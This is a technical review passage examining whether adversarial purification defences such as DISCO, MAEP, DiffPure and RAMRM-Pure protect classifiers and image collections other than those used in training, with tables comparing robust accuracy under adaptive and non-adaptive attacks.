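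A larger perturbation budget does not necessarily make adversarial images transfer to other classifiers. At 16/255, the PGD images made on the ResNet-50 fooled the other three classifiers only 6.2% of the time. OPS, an attack designed to transfer between classifiers, succeeded 14.3% of the time at 4/255 and 71.9% at 16/255. Changing the classifier used to make the images had an even larger effect. When Wang and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B at 16/255, the images fooled four normally trained classifiers 78.5% of the time.

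The same attack algorithm and budget can therefore leave undefended classifiers with about 94% or about 21% accuracy, depending on where the attack images came from. A result from the first experiment means little unless we also know B's accuracy on the same images without the purifier. A better score would count only the images that fool B on its own and report how many of them the purifier corrects.

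### Evidence from attackers who ignore the purifier

HGD, the 2018 denoiser that learns from a classifier's internal features, was an early purifier offered for use with classifiers other than the one that guided its training. In 2019, Li and colleagues compared it with their own adversarially trained auto-encoder and classed it among defences that claim security only against "oblivious", or non-adaptive, attacks, so its evidence belongs to the first two experiments.

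Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini broke HGD in 2018 with an attack that took the denoiser into account. Li and colleagues confirmed the weakness by running PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, which left accuracy at 1.3% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and 9.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The undefended classifiers scored 1.6% and 10.4%, so HGD gave no measurable protection against this attacker, and moving it to a different classifier could hardly have lowered accuracy further.

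NRP, from 2020, trains with the features of a separate network, so any classifier it protects is in a sense new to it. Its developers also demonstrated it with object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and with segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Changing the task is a larger change than swapping classifiers, and it makes the baseline even more important, because an image altered to change a classifier's single answer may leave a detector's boxes almost where they were. A test of NRP against an informed attacker would need an attack that follows the gradient through both NRP and the detector.

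DISCO is easier to assess because its training attacks came from a known classifier, a ResNet-18 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to Chen and Lu, DISCO balances clean and robust accuracy well across different classifiers. In their own comparison, they put DISCO in front of a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, so if they used the published purifier, they also tested it with classifiers other than the one used in its training.

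The second experiment tested DISCO against new attacks computed on the new classifier alone. On ImageNet at 4/255, DISCO scored 77.54% on clean images and 70.44% under AutoAttack, and it also did well on CIFAR-10. The undefended classifiers scored 0% under the same attacks, so DISCO can remove perturbations made for a network that played no part in its training. But this only helps against an attacker who doesn't know about DISCO. Under exact-gradient attacks, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to zero.

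MAEP uses the same purification loss as DISCO, but there is no equivalent evidence that it protects other classifiers. In both versions of their paper, Chen and Lu claim that MAEP transfers to other attacks and image collections, not to other classifiers, and they report no test that changes only the classifier. When they move MAEP from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the classifier changes from a WideResNet-28-10 to a ResNet-50, but the images and their resolution change too. Their check with a ResNet-18 didn't use a purifier. The paper doesn't name the classifier used to generate MAEP's training attacks, so the main CIFAR-10 result could already involve a change of classifier.

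Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure, which is trained without a classifier, with ResNets, WideResNets and a vision transformer. Their attack accounted for the purifier, so in principle this was the third experiment, but the attack used the adjoint method, which overstated DiffPure's robustness. Similar scores across the three families would therefore be weak evidence that DiffPure's true robustness is similar across them.

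### An informed attacker on handwritten digits

In the third experiment, which used MNIST, Li and colleagues trained their auto-encoder with one classifier, X, then moved it to four others, A, B, C and D, which had been trained only on clean images. X, A, B and C are convolutional networks, which detect patterns in small neighbourhoods of an image. D has only fully connected layers and treats the image as a list of pixels. For every pairing, they computed new attacks on the auto-encoder and classifier together.

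They also trained a second version of the auto-encoder with X, A and B at once.

| Classifier protected | Trained with X: clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Trained with X, A and B: clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99.1 | 94.8 | 82.7 | – | – | – |
| A | 98.1 | 90.7 | 76.9 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 85.0 |
| B | 96.8 | 88.2 | 71.7 | 99.1 | 93.8 | 81.8 |
| C | 96.5 | 90.9 | 77.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 81.2 |
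| D | 79.7 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 95.0 | 85.4 | 69.7 |

*Accuracy (%) on MNIST, from Li and colleagues. PGD has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and Carlini-Wagner is an ℓ2 attack.*

The auto-encoder loses 4 to 7 points under PGD and up to 11 under the Carlini-Wagner attack when it is moved from X to another convolutional network. With D, it loses 23 points under PGD and 32.5 under Carlini-Wagner.

Much of the accuracy lost with D is unrelated to attacks. Accuracy on clean images falls from 99.1% with X to 79.7% with D, which suggests that D does not work well with the auto-encoder's output. With X, the pipeline keeps 95.7% of its clean accuracy under PGD. If it kept the same proportion with D, its accuracy under PGD would be about 76%. Roughly 19 points of the 23-point drop under PGD therefore come from lower clean accuracy, and only 4 from weaker resistance to the attack. By the same calculation, each accounts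 for about half of the drop under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Training with three classifiers helped most with D, where transfer had been worst. Clean accuracy rose to 95.0% and accuracy under PGD rose by 13.6 points, although none of the three training classifiers resembled D. With C, the gain under PGD was only 2.5 points. The scores with A and B don't measure transfer because both classifiers were used in the combined training, although Li and colleagues say that this training improved transfer in all cases.

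These are good results for an informed attack, but MNIST is an unusually easy test. The scores also come from a single run on 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of nearly 2 points at 90% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the auto-encoder performed poorly even with the classifier it was trained with. The undefended classifier labelled 89.2% of clean images correctly, but the pipeline labelled only 63.5% correctly, and its accuracy fell to 43.6% under PGD at 8/255 and 0.2% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Li and colleagues left the transfer test on CIFAR-10 to future work, calling transfer between the larger networks used there "a challenging research topic".

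### RAMRM-Pure with two new classifiers

In a more recent test, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned RAMRM-Pure with a WideResNet-28-10. They then replaced that classifier with a WideResNet-70-16 (a larger network of the same type) and with a ResNet-50, without retraining the purifier.

| Purifier | WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
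| DiffPure | – | – | 42.20 | 60.80 | 38.02 | 54.74 |
| RAMRM-Pure, MAE | 45.15 | 60.72 | 44.27 | 62.42 | 43.72 | 60.08 |
| RAMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | 62.13 | 73.57 | 58.37 | 68.55 | 54.22 | 67.15 |

*Robust accuracy (%) at ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 1, from Dou and colleagues. RAMRM-Pure was fine-tuned with the WideResNet-28-10, whose scores come from the main CIFAR-10 results.*

The appendix with the transfer results doesn't include the name of the attack algorithm or the dataset. The results are probably from the third experiment, on CIFAR-10, because DiffPure's scores with the WideResNet-70-16 are the same as in the main CIFAR-10 table, which uses PGD on the whole pipeline. The scores are also low enough to suggest an adaptive attack, since the same purifiers keep about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker ignores them.

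The attack images were more likely generated anew for each new pipeline than reused from the pipeline with the old classifier. Reused images would have measured attack transfer and should have been less effective against the new pipelines, but the MaskDiT version scored lower with both new classifiers than with the old one.

Dou and colleagues conclude that RAMRM-Pure shows "strong transferability". The masked-autoencoder version supports this, since its scores change by less than 2 points in either direction. The MaskDiT version loses 4 to 5 points with the larger WideResNet and 6 to 8 with the ResNet-50, but it still leads DiffPure by at least 7 points in every test.

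Part of that loss may come from the ResNet-50 being harder to protect. DiffPure wasn't trained with any of these classifiers, but it still scores 4 points lower at ℓ∞ and 6 points lower at ℓ2 with the ResNet-50 than with the WideResNet-70-16. The transfer table also omits clean accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the new classifiers were less accurate on purified images in general or only on attacked ones.

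### How much of the fine-tuning transfers

AMRM-Pure, which is RAMRM-Pure without fine-tuning, is a better baseline than DiffPure for measuring how well fine-tuning transfers when both purifiers are used with the same new classifier. RAMRM-Pure's lead over DiffPure doesn't measure this, because the MaskDiT version was already ahead of DiffPure before fine-tuning. Dou and colleagues report AMRM-Pure's scores for the WideResNet-70-16, along with a second set of RAMRM-Pure scores for that classifier.

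The second set is generally higher. Dou and colleagues don't say which classifier they used to fine-tune the purifier for that set, but it was presumably the WideResNet-70-16 itself, because otherwise both sets would describe the same purifier and classifier and should agree.

| Version and norm | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with WideResNet-28-10 | Second set, presumably fine-tuned with WideResNet-70-16 |
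|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ℓ∞ | 42.21 | 44.27 | 47.92 |
| MAE, ℓ2 | 56.77 | 62.42 | 60.95 |
| MaskDiT, ℓ∞ | 52.07 | 58.37 | 63.94 |
| MaskDiT, ℓ2 | 66.55 | 68.55 | 75.50 |

*Robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16, from Dou and colleagues.*

On this reading, fine-tuning a purifier with the classifier it will protect adds 7.7 points on average, and fine-tuning it with the other classifier adds 4.0, so about half of the benefit transfers. The proportion ranges from about 20% for MaskDiT to over 100% for the masked autoencoder, both at ℓ2. With 512 test images, much of this variation could be due to chance.

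The classifier labels in the paper may also be unreliable. One table, which compares four attacks, lists the classifier as a WideResNet-70-16, but three of the four PGD scores for the AMRM-Pure family are identical to the main results for the WideResNet-28-10. If a similar mix-up affected the second set of scores, the estimate of one half would be wrong. The comparison with no fine-tuning would still suggest that some of the benefit transfers, because all four scores in the middle column are higher than those to their left.

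### A purifier that never used a classifier

AMRM-Pure allows a direct check of whether a purifier trained without a classifier protects every classifier equally well, since only its fine-tuned variant uses one. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was slightly higher with the WideResNet-70-16 than with the WideResNet-28-10.

On SVHN, however, the masked-autoencoder version's robust accuracy was much lower with the larger network, falling from 27.59% to 17.11% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 and from 55.29% to 32.75% under ℓ2 attacks of size 1. The larger network classified purified clean images slightly better, with accuracy rising from 94.54% to 94.97%. The MaskDiT version lost only 0.5 and 2.6 points of robust accuracy under the same two attacks.

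Dou and colleagues don't discuss the drop. They say the larger classifier gives better results, which is true on CIFAR-10 but not for this purifier on SVHN. They may have used different purifier settings for the two classifiers, or one of the figures may be wrong. If the scores are right, training a purifier without a classifier removes only one reason for protection to depend on the classifier. Another reason is that the purifier always leaves some of the perturbation behind, and one network can be more sensitive to the remainder than another.

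### Do classifiers share the weaknesses that attacks exploit?

The usual explanation for transfer is that different classifiers learn similar features from similar images, so an attack exploits much the same weaknesses in each. A purifier that learned to protect those features for one classifier would then help the others.

Wang and colleagues' results give this explanation little support for normally trained classifiers. For each colour value in an image, they recorded whether raising it would noticeably increase the classifier's loss, noticeably reduce it, or do neither. The maps for normally trained classifiers had almost no similarity to each other, which fits the transferred attack's 2.8% success rate. Adversarially trained classifiers had more similar maps, and attacks transferred between them more often. PGD images made on a robust Swin-B at 4/255 fooled a robust ViT-B 13.6% of the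 time, compared with 42.0% for a direct attack.

Adversarial images rarely transferred between classifiers trained differently, even when the classifiers shared an architecture. Images made on a normally trained ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, and images made on the robust network fooled the normal one 5.6% of the time. A thorough test of a purifier should therefore also change how the classifier was trained. Dou and colleagues report changing the architecture but not the training method.

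If normally trained classifiers share few weak spots, DISCO's success with new classifiers probably has another cause. Its loss rewards restoring the original colours, whichever classifier the perturbation was meant to fool. Perturbations made for two networks may have different patterns but still both be faint, irregular changes that rarely occur in photographs. A purifier could learn to remove such changes without learning what a particular classifier is sensitive to.

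### How a purifier can fit one classifier too closely

A loss based on a classifier's output rewards the purifier only for changes that affect that output. For example, an image might have two pixels, each with a clean value of 0.52. Classifier A labels the image a cat if the first pixel is above 0.5, and classifier B does so if the second pixel is. If an attacker lowers both pixels to 0.49, both classifiers mislabel the image.

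A purifier trained only on A's outputs might return (0.55, 0.49). A now gives the correct label, so the purifier's loss is low, but B is still wrong because the training didn't require the purifier to repair the second pixel. A pixel loss would measure an error of 0.03 on each pixel and train the purifier to restore both.

Both purifiers with transfer results against an informed attacker are exposed to this problem. Li and colleagues set the weight of the pixel term to zero for MNIST, and the fine-tuning loss Dou and colleagues give for RAMRM-Pure contains only the classification loss, so it is somewhat surprising that so much of their protection transferred. One reason may be that real classifiers overlap far more than A and B do in the example, since each uses information from the whole image. It may also have helped that RAMRM-Pure started from a model that had already learned to reconstruct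 ordinary images.

Lin and colleagues keep the generative model's own loss when they fine-tune AToP, which should limit how closely the purifier can fit one classifier. Training with several classifiers, as Li and colleagues did, addresses the problem more directly, because it gives less reward to a change that helps one classifier but harms another.

### When a classifier can't read purified images

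A purifier may remove the attack but still return images that the new classifier handles badly. Chen and Lu describe how this could happen with diffusion purifiers. Developers usually train classifiers on altered copies of each image, with shifted colours, rotations or blends of two pictures, so that the classifiers learn to handle varied images. They avoid most of these alterations when training a diffusion model, which would otherwise learn to generate unnatural pictures. The purifier therefore tends to make an unusual image more like the images it was trained on, and may change details that the classifier could have used.

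Chen and Lu make this argument about unfamiliar images, but it also applies to unfamiliar classifiers. Two classifiers trained with different alterations could classify the same purified image differently. Chen and Lu also point out that designers usually choose a purifier's settings by measuring accuracy on validation images, which can hide how much the images have deteriorated. If the designer measures that accuracy with A, the settings will favour kinds of damage that have little effect on A's accuracy but may reduce B's more. This would explain the auto-encoder's poor clean accuracy with the fully connected network D better than a failure to remove the attack would.

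A few defences, such as NIM-MAE and PurSAMERE, avoid the problem by training the classifier on purified images, but then an operator can't add the purifier to an existing classifier without retraining it.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Most of these tests use convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues include vision transformers and a vision-language model in their 2026 study, but they don't test these models with a purifier.

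The vision-language tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. Its image encoder turns a picture into features that the language model can use. The tests kept the language model fixed and compared CLIP, a normally trained encoder, with three adversarially trained ones. PGD at 4/255 made the system with CLIP answer wrongly 35.0% of the time, but the same images fooled the systems with adversarially trained encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks transferred between different adversarially trained encoders succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with about 13% to 14% for direct attacks.

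These results concern robust encoders rather than purifiers, but they show that the first experiment would be just as misleading here, because a robust encoder would resist more than 99% of attack images made with CLIP even without a purifier. In the third experiment, the attacker would have to compute the gradient of the answer's loss through the language model, the encoder and the purifier. Wang and colleagues already do this for the system without a purifier, lowering the probability the model assigns to each word of the correct answer. A single-pass purifier such as DISCO or MAEP would add little computation, but a diffusion purifier would add far more.

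## Does a purifier trained on one set of images protect another?

An operator with a small or unusual image collection may have no purifier trained on it and would need to use one trained on other images. Chen and Lu call this kind of transfer "defense transferability" and argue that training a new diffusion model for every collection is impractical.

Ho and Vasconcelos use almost the same phrase, "defense transfer", to describe how a defence carries over to a different attack. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the score of their purifier, DISCO, ranged from 45.49% under MI-FGSM, a multi-step relative of FGSM that uses momentum, to 85.79% under an improved PGD. Changing the image collection affected DISCO far less in Chen and Lu's tests. All of these tests are non-adaptive.

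### Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are closely related but show different kinds of object. Chen and Lu compared purifiers trained on the same dataset they were tested on with purifiers trained on the other dataset. All the tests used a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Purifier | Test images | Trained on the same collection: clean | Robust | Trained on the other collection: clean | Robust |
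|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 89.58 | 89.45 | 94.50 | 69.00 |
| DISCO | CIFAR-10 | 89.26 | 85.33 | 89.78 | 87.44 |
| MAEP | CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 88.73 | 91.58 | 84.73 |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-100 | 61.98 | 61.19 | 81.00 | 40.00 |
| DISCO | CIFAR-100 | 69.78 | 76.91 | 72.50 | 69.22 |
| MAEP | CIFAR-100 | 73.67 | 76.22 | 75.37 | 68.75 |

*Accuracy (%) under non-adaptive attacks, from Chen and Lu. The undefended classifiers score 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 81.66% on clean CIFAR-100 images.*

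DiffPure loses about 20 points of robust accuracy in both directions. DISCO and MAEP lose much less, and DISCO even gains two points on CIFAR-10. The two forms of ScoreOpt, which also uses a diffusion model, score 42.83% and 54.37% when moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

In the text, Chen and Lu say DiffPure fell from 89.45% to 69.00% when a CIFAR-10 purifier was applied to CIFAR-100. The table's caption describes the reverse, a CIFAR-100 purifier applied to CIFAR-10. The caption must be right, because the undefended accuracy listed with those scores is the CIFAR-10 classifier's.

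Chen and Lu don't give the sample size, but DiffPure's four scores after the move probably come from around 200 images, because all four are exact multiples of half a point. A score on all 10,000 test images would be a multiple of half a point only about one time in 50. With 200 images, the margin of error on the robust scores would be 6 to 7 points, too small to explain a 20-point drop.

The table doesn't show that masking helps a purifier transfer. DISCO uses no masking, yet its robust accuracy after transfer is 2.7 points higher than MAEP's on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. MAEP has higher clean accuracy.

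DISCO is an imperfect control, though. According to Chen and Lu, its encoder had already been trained on an additional image dataset, which may have helped it with unfamiliar images. The version trained on CIFAR-100 was also trained on attacks against a WideResNet, the type of network used in the test, which might explain why it did better on CIFAR-10 than the version trained on CIFAR-10. A direct test of how masking affects transfer would train MAEP without masking and then apply it to another dataset, but Chen and Lu varied the masking ratio only within CIFAR-10.

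The size of the CIFAR-100 losses is also uncertain, because the starting scores are too high to be true robust accuracies. The true values could be at most 69.78% for DISCO and 70.96% for MAEP. Measured from those values, the transfer lowers DISCO's accuracy by less than 1 point and MAEP's by about 2, instead of the 7 or 8 in the table.

A little training on the new images made only a small difference. In the first version of their paper, Chen and Lu briefly fine-tuned an MAEP trained on a different set of images, using LoRA. On CIFAR-100, this raised robust accuracy from 68.75% to 70.37% in one table and to 69.83% in another. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 84.73% to 85.55% in one table but fell to 84.55% in the other.

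### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

A version of MAEP trained only on CIFAR-10 reportedly protects an ImageNet classifier better than diffusion purifiers trained on ImageNet itself.

| Purifier | Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEP | CIFAR-10 | 77.84 | 70.62 |
| DISCO | CIFAR-10 | 76.61 | 69.12 |
| MAEP | ImageNet | 77.97 | 73.94 |
| DISCO | ImageNet | 77.54 | 70.44 |
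| DiffPure | ImageNet | 70.01 | 67.11 |
| ScoreOpt | ImageNet | 70.07 | 66.02 |

*Results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 under non-adaptive AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, from Chen and Lu. Without a purifier, the classifier scores 80.85% on clean images.*

Comparing the purifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with those trained on ImageNet is the more useful test of transfer, because both were tested with the same classifier and budget. Training on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points for MAEP and 1.3 for DISCO, and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point for each. The gap between MAEP's 70.62% here and its 88.73% on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure transfer, because the images, resolution, classifier and budget all differ. The smaller budget can't explain the lower score, since MAEP drops further, to 66.19%, at 8/255.

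MAEP's lead over the diffusion purifiers is smaller than Chen and Lu suggest. Its average of clean and robust accuracy is 74.23%, compared with 68.60% for DiffPure and 68.05% for ScoreOpt. Chen and Lu describe these averages as clean accuracy and give MAEP's as about 75%. In robust accuracy alone, MAEP leads DiffPure by 3.5 points.

Even that lead is doubtful. Chen and Lu mark DiffPure's scores as copied from its paper, but in that paper Nie and colleagues report 67.79% clean accuracy and 67.01% under the non-adaptive attack, with a spread of about 1 point. In the first version of the MAEP paper, DiffPure's scores have a spread of 12 points, roughly what one would expect between groups of only 14 or 15 images. If the scores come from another paper, that paper's ResNet-50 may also have been less accurate before purification. Chen and Lu still subtract DiffPure's clean accuracy from their own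 classifier's 80.85% and attribute the whole 10-point difference to purification.

An attacker who knows about the purifier could change the ranking. DiffPure with a ResNet-50 scored 40.93% under Nie and colleagues' adaptive AutoAttack, but their gradient method made the attack weaker than it should have been. MAEP has no adaptive score on ImageNet.

High scores in the non-adaptive test also don't require much knowledge of ImageNet. In Wang and colleagues' PGD test at the same budget, JPEG compression alone left about 81% of images correctly labelled, while the CIFAR-10 version of MAEP preserves at most 87% of the ResNet-50's correct answers. The two tests use different attacks and images, but a transfer test like this should include a simple filter to show how much of the protection depends on training.

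Neither version of the paper explains how Chen and Lu applied a model built for 32 × 32 images to ImageNet. The first says only that they used it "without any finetuning". They probably didn't shrink each image to 32 × 32, because the classifier could hardly have labelled 77.84% of such blurred images correctly.

They could have cut each 224 × 224 image into 49 tiles of the size MAEP was built for, or extended the position codes to cover the whole image. With 2 × 2 patches, the second option would mean 12,544 patches instead of 256, and each layer would need about 2,400 times as many comparisons between patches as for a CIFAR-10 image. Tiling therefore seems more likely. In that case, MAEP rarely received a whole object, and its protection must have come from correcting local texture, which may vary less between collections than objects do. DISCO avoids the problem because it accepts images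 of any size.

### Why a diffusion purifier may damage unfamiliar images

Chen and Lu's explanation starts from an unfamiliar image y, which they write as

y = Ax + n

where x is an image like those in the training set, A is a transformation such as a change of colour, and n is noise. They argue that the moderate noise a diffusion purifier adds, followed by the backward run, moves the image part of the way towards the training set, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

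A one-dimensional example from Nie and colleagues, which they use to check their gradients, makes it possible to calculate the size of this effect. Suppose a feature of the training images follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. If an incoming image has the value v, a perfect diffusion model returns on average

v · αs² / (1 − α + αs²)

where α falls as the purifier adds more noise. With α at 0.9 and s at 1, the result is 0.9v, so the feature barely changes. With s at 0.2, it is only 0.26v. The purifier makes the largest corrections to features that vary least in its training images.

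This helps against attacks, which often add patterns that are rare in photographs. But an unusual colour or texture can also be rare in the training set, and nothing in the formula distinguishes it from an attack. The classifier may classify images with that colour correctly if it was trained on images with altered colours.

DISCO and MAEP, by contrast, learn to make only small corrections to the pixels they receive, which limits the damage they can do to an unfamiliar image. On ImageNet, MAEP's output has a structural similarity of 0.93 to the original, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.73 for DiffPure.

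The CIFAR results contradict part of this explanation. If DiffPure moved unfamiliar images towards its training set, its clean accuracy should fall on a new collection. It rises from 89.58% to 94.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.98% to 81.00% on CIFAR-100, within a point of the accuracy without a purifier. Only its robust accuracy falls. Adding too little noise would produce this pattern, because it would leave both the picture and the attack mostly intact. In Nie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, lowering the noise setting from 0.1 to 0.075 raised clean accuracy from 89.02% to 91.03%, so 94.50% would suggest an even lower setting. Chen and Lu don't discuss the increase or give the noise level for each run. Until someone repeats the test with matching settings, DiffPure's 20-point losses are weak evidence about unfamiliar images.

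Not every diffusion model damages clean images. DDA, which uses a blurred copy of the input to guide the backward run, has a clean accuracy of 77.92% on ImageNet, almost the same as MAEP's. But it also leaves the attack in place, as its near-zero robust accuracy showed. How closely a purifier follows its input may matter more than whether it uses a diffusion model.

Liu and Wei found that diffusion purification moves attacked images, as a group, closer to clean ones. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a pre-trained network extracts from two sets of images. The distance fell after purification, but across methods and noise levels, robustness was not consistently higher when the distance was shorter. The movement towards typical images that Chen and Lu blame for the damage therefore seems real, but it doesn't fully explain the protection.

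### Changed colours and other corruptions

To test the effect of colour separately, Chen and Lu made ColoredImageNet. They chose 20 images from the ImageNet test set and transferred the colour style of each to the other photographs, making the collection 20 times its original size. The objects and their shapes stay the same, so this test isolates colour better than switching to a different image collection does.

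DiffPure, ScoreOpt and MimicDiffusion lost about twice as much accuracy as MAEP on the recoloured images, though Chen and Lu report the individual results only as bar charts. The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy the classifier loses from recolouring alone. If that loss were 5 points, a total loss of 6 points with MAEP and 12 with a diffusion purifier would mean that the purifiers themselves caused losses of 1 and 7 points, which differ by much more than a factor of two.

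This result agrees with a limitation that Nie and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. They wrote that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours and that DiffPure therefore can't defend against colour-related corruptions.

Chen and Lu also used colour-related corruptions from ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificially degraded ImageNet photographs. Robust accuracy again fell more for the diffusion purifiers, and ScoreOpt did particularly badly. They excluded DDA because it resists attacks poorly. That is reasonable for a test of robust accuracy, but it leaves out the only diffusion method in their comparison designed for corrupted images.

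### Evidence from other diffusion models

Tests of image restoration offer some independent support for Chen and Lu's explanation. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) tested models trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, on a different set of human faces and on animal faces. Every method performed worse on these images, and the diffusion models' perceptual quality dropped sharply. When filling a large missing box in an animal picture, the diffusion models often produced structure that belonged to their training images. Simpler models with fewer parameters gave results that were too smooth but consistent with the rest of the picture.

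Filling a large hole is an extreme case, because the input contains no information about what belongs there. A purifier receives the whole image under moderate noise, so it has less to fill in. The benchmark also included no attacks, so it provides evidence about damage to unfamiliar images but not about robustness.

Training on pairs doesn't guarantee transfer either. *BridgePure* (2024) presents a model that removes the protective noise owners add to their pictures to stop others from training a good classifier on them. The model learns from pairs of protected and unprotected images. When a version trained on CIFAR-100 cleaned CIFAR-10 images, classifiers trained on the results scored over 90% for two types of protection and below 80% for the rest. When a version trained on CIFAR-10 cleaned CIFAR-100 images, accuracy was below 60% for all nine types. Some of this gap arises because CIFAR-100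 is harder to classify, but its greater variety of objects may also make it a better training set for a purifier.

Diffusion purifiers have more favourable results, though these come from the papers that introduced them. *DBLP* (2025) describes a fast purifier of this kind that learns from ℓ∞ attacks. With weights trained on ImageNet, it substantially improved the purification of attacked face images, which the paper presents as generalisation across domains and resolutions. ImageNet is broad, so moving from it to faces may be easier than moving from ten kinds of object to a hundred.

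*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes DiffCAP, a purifier that sets its noise level by adding noise until the features a vision-language model extracts from the image become stable. It then removes the noise. The threshold for stability comes from a small calibration set and stayed at 0.958 ± 0.003 when that set varied from 100 to 300 image pairs. The paper also tests DiffCAP on handwritten digits at ℓ∞ 4/255 and concludes that recalibrating on unfamiliar images brings only a minor improvement. If such a threshold also works on other collections, a diffusion purifier could adjust its noise to each image, and a test like the one between the CIFAR collections would depend less on a noise level chosen in advance.
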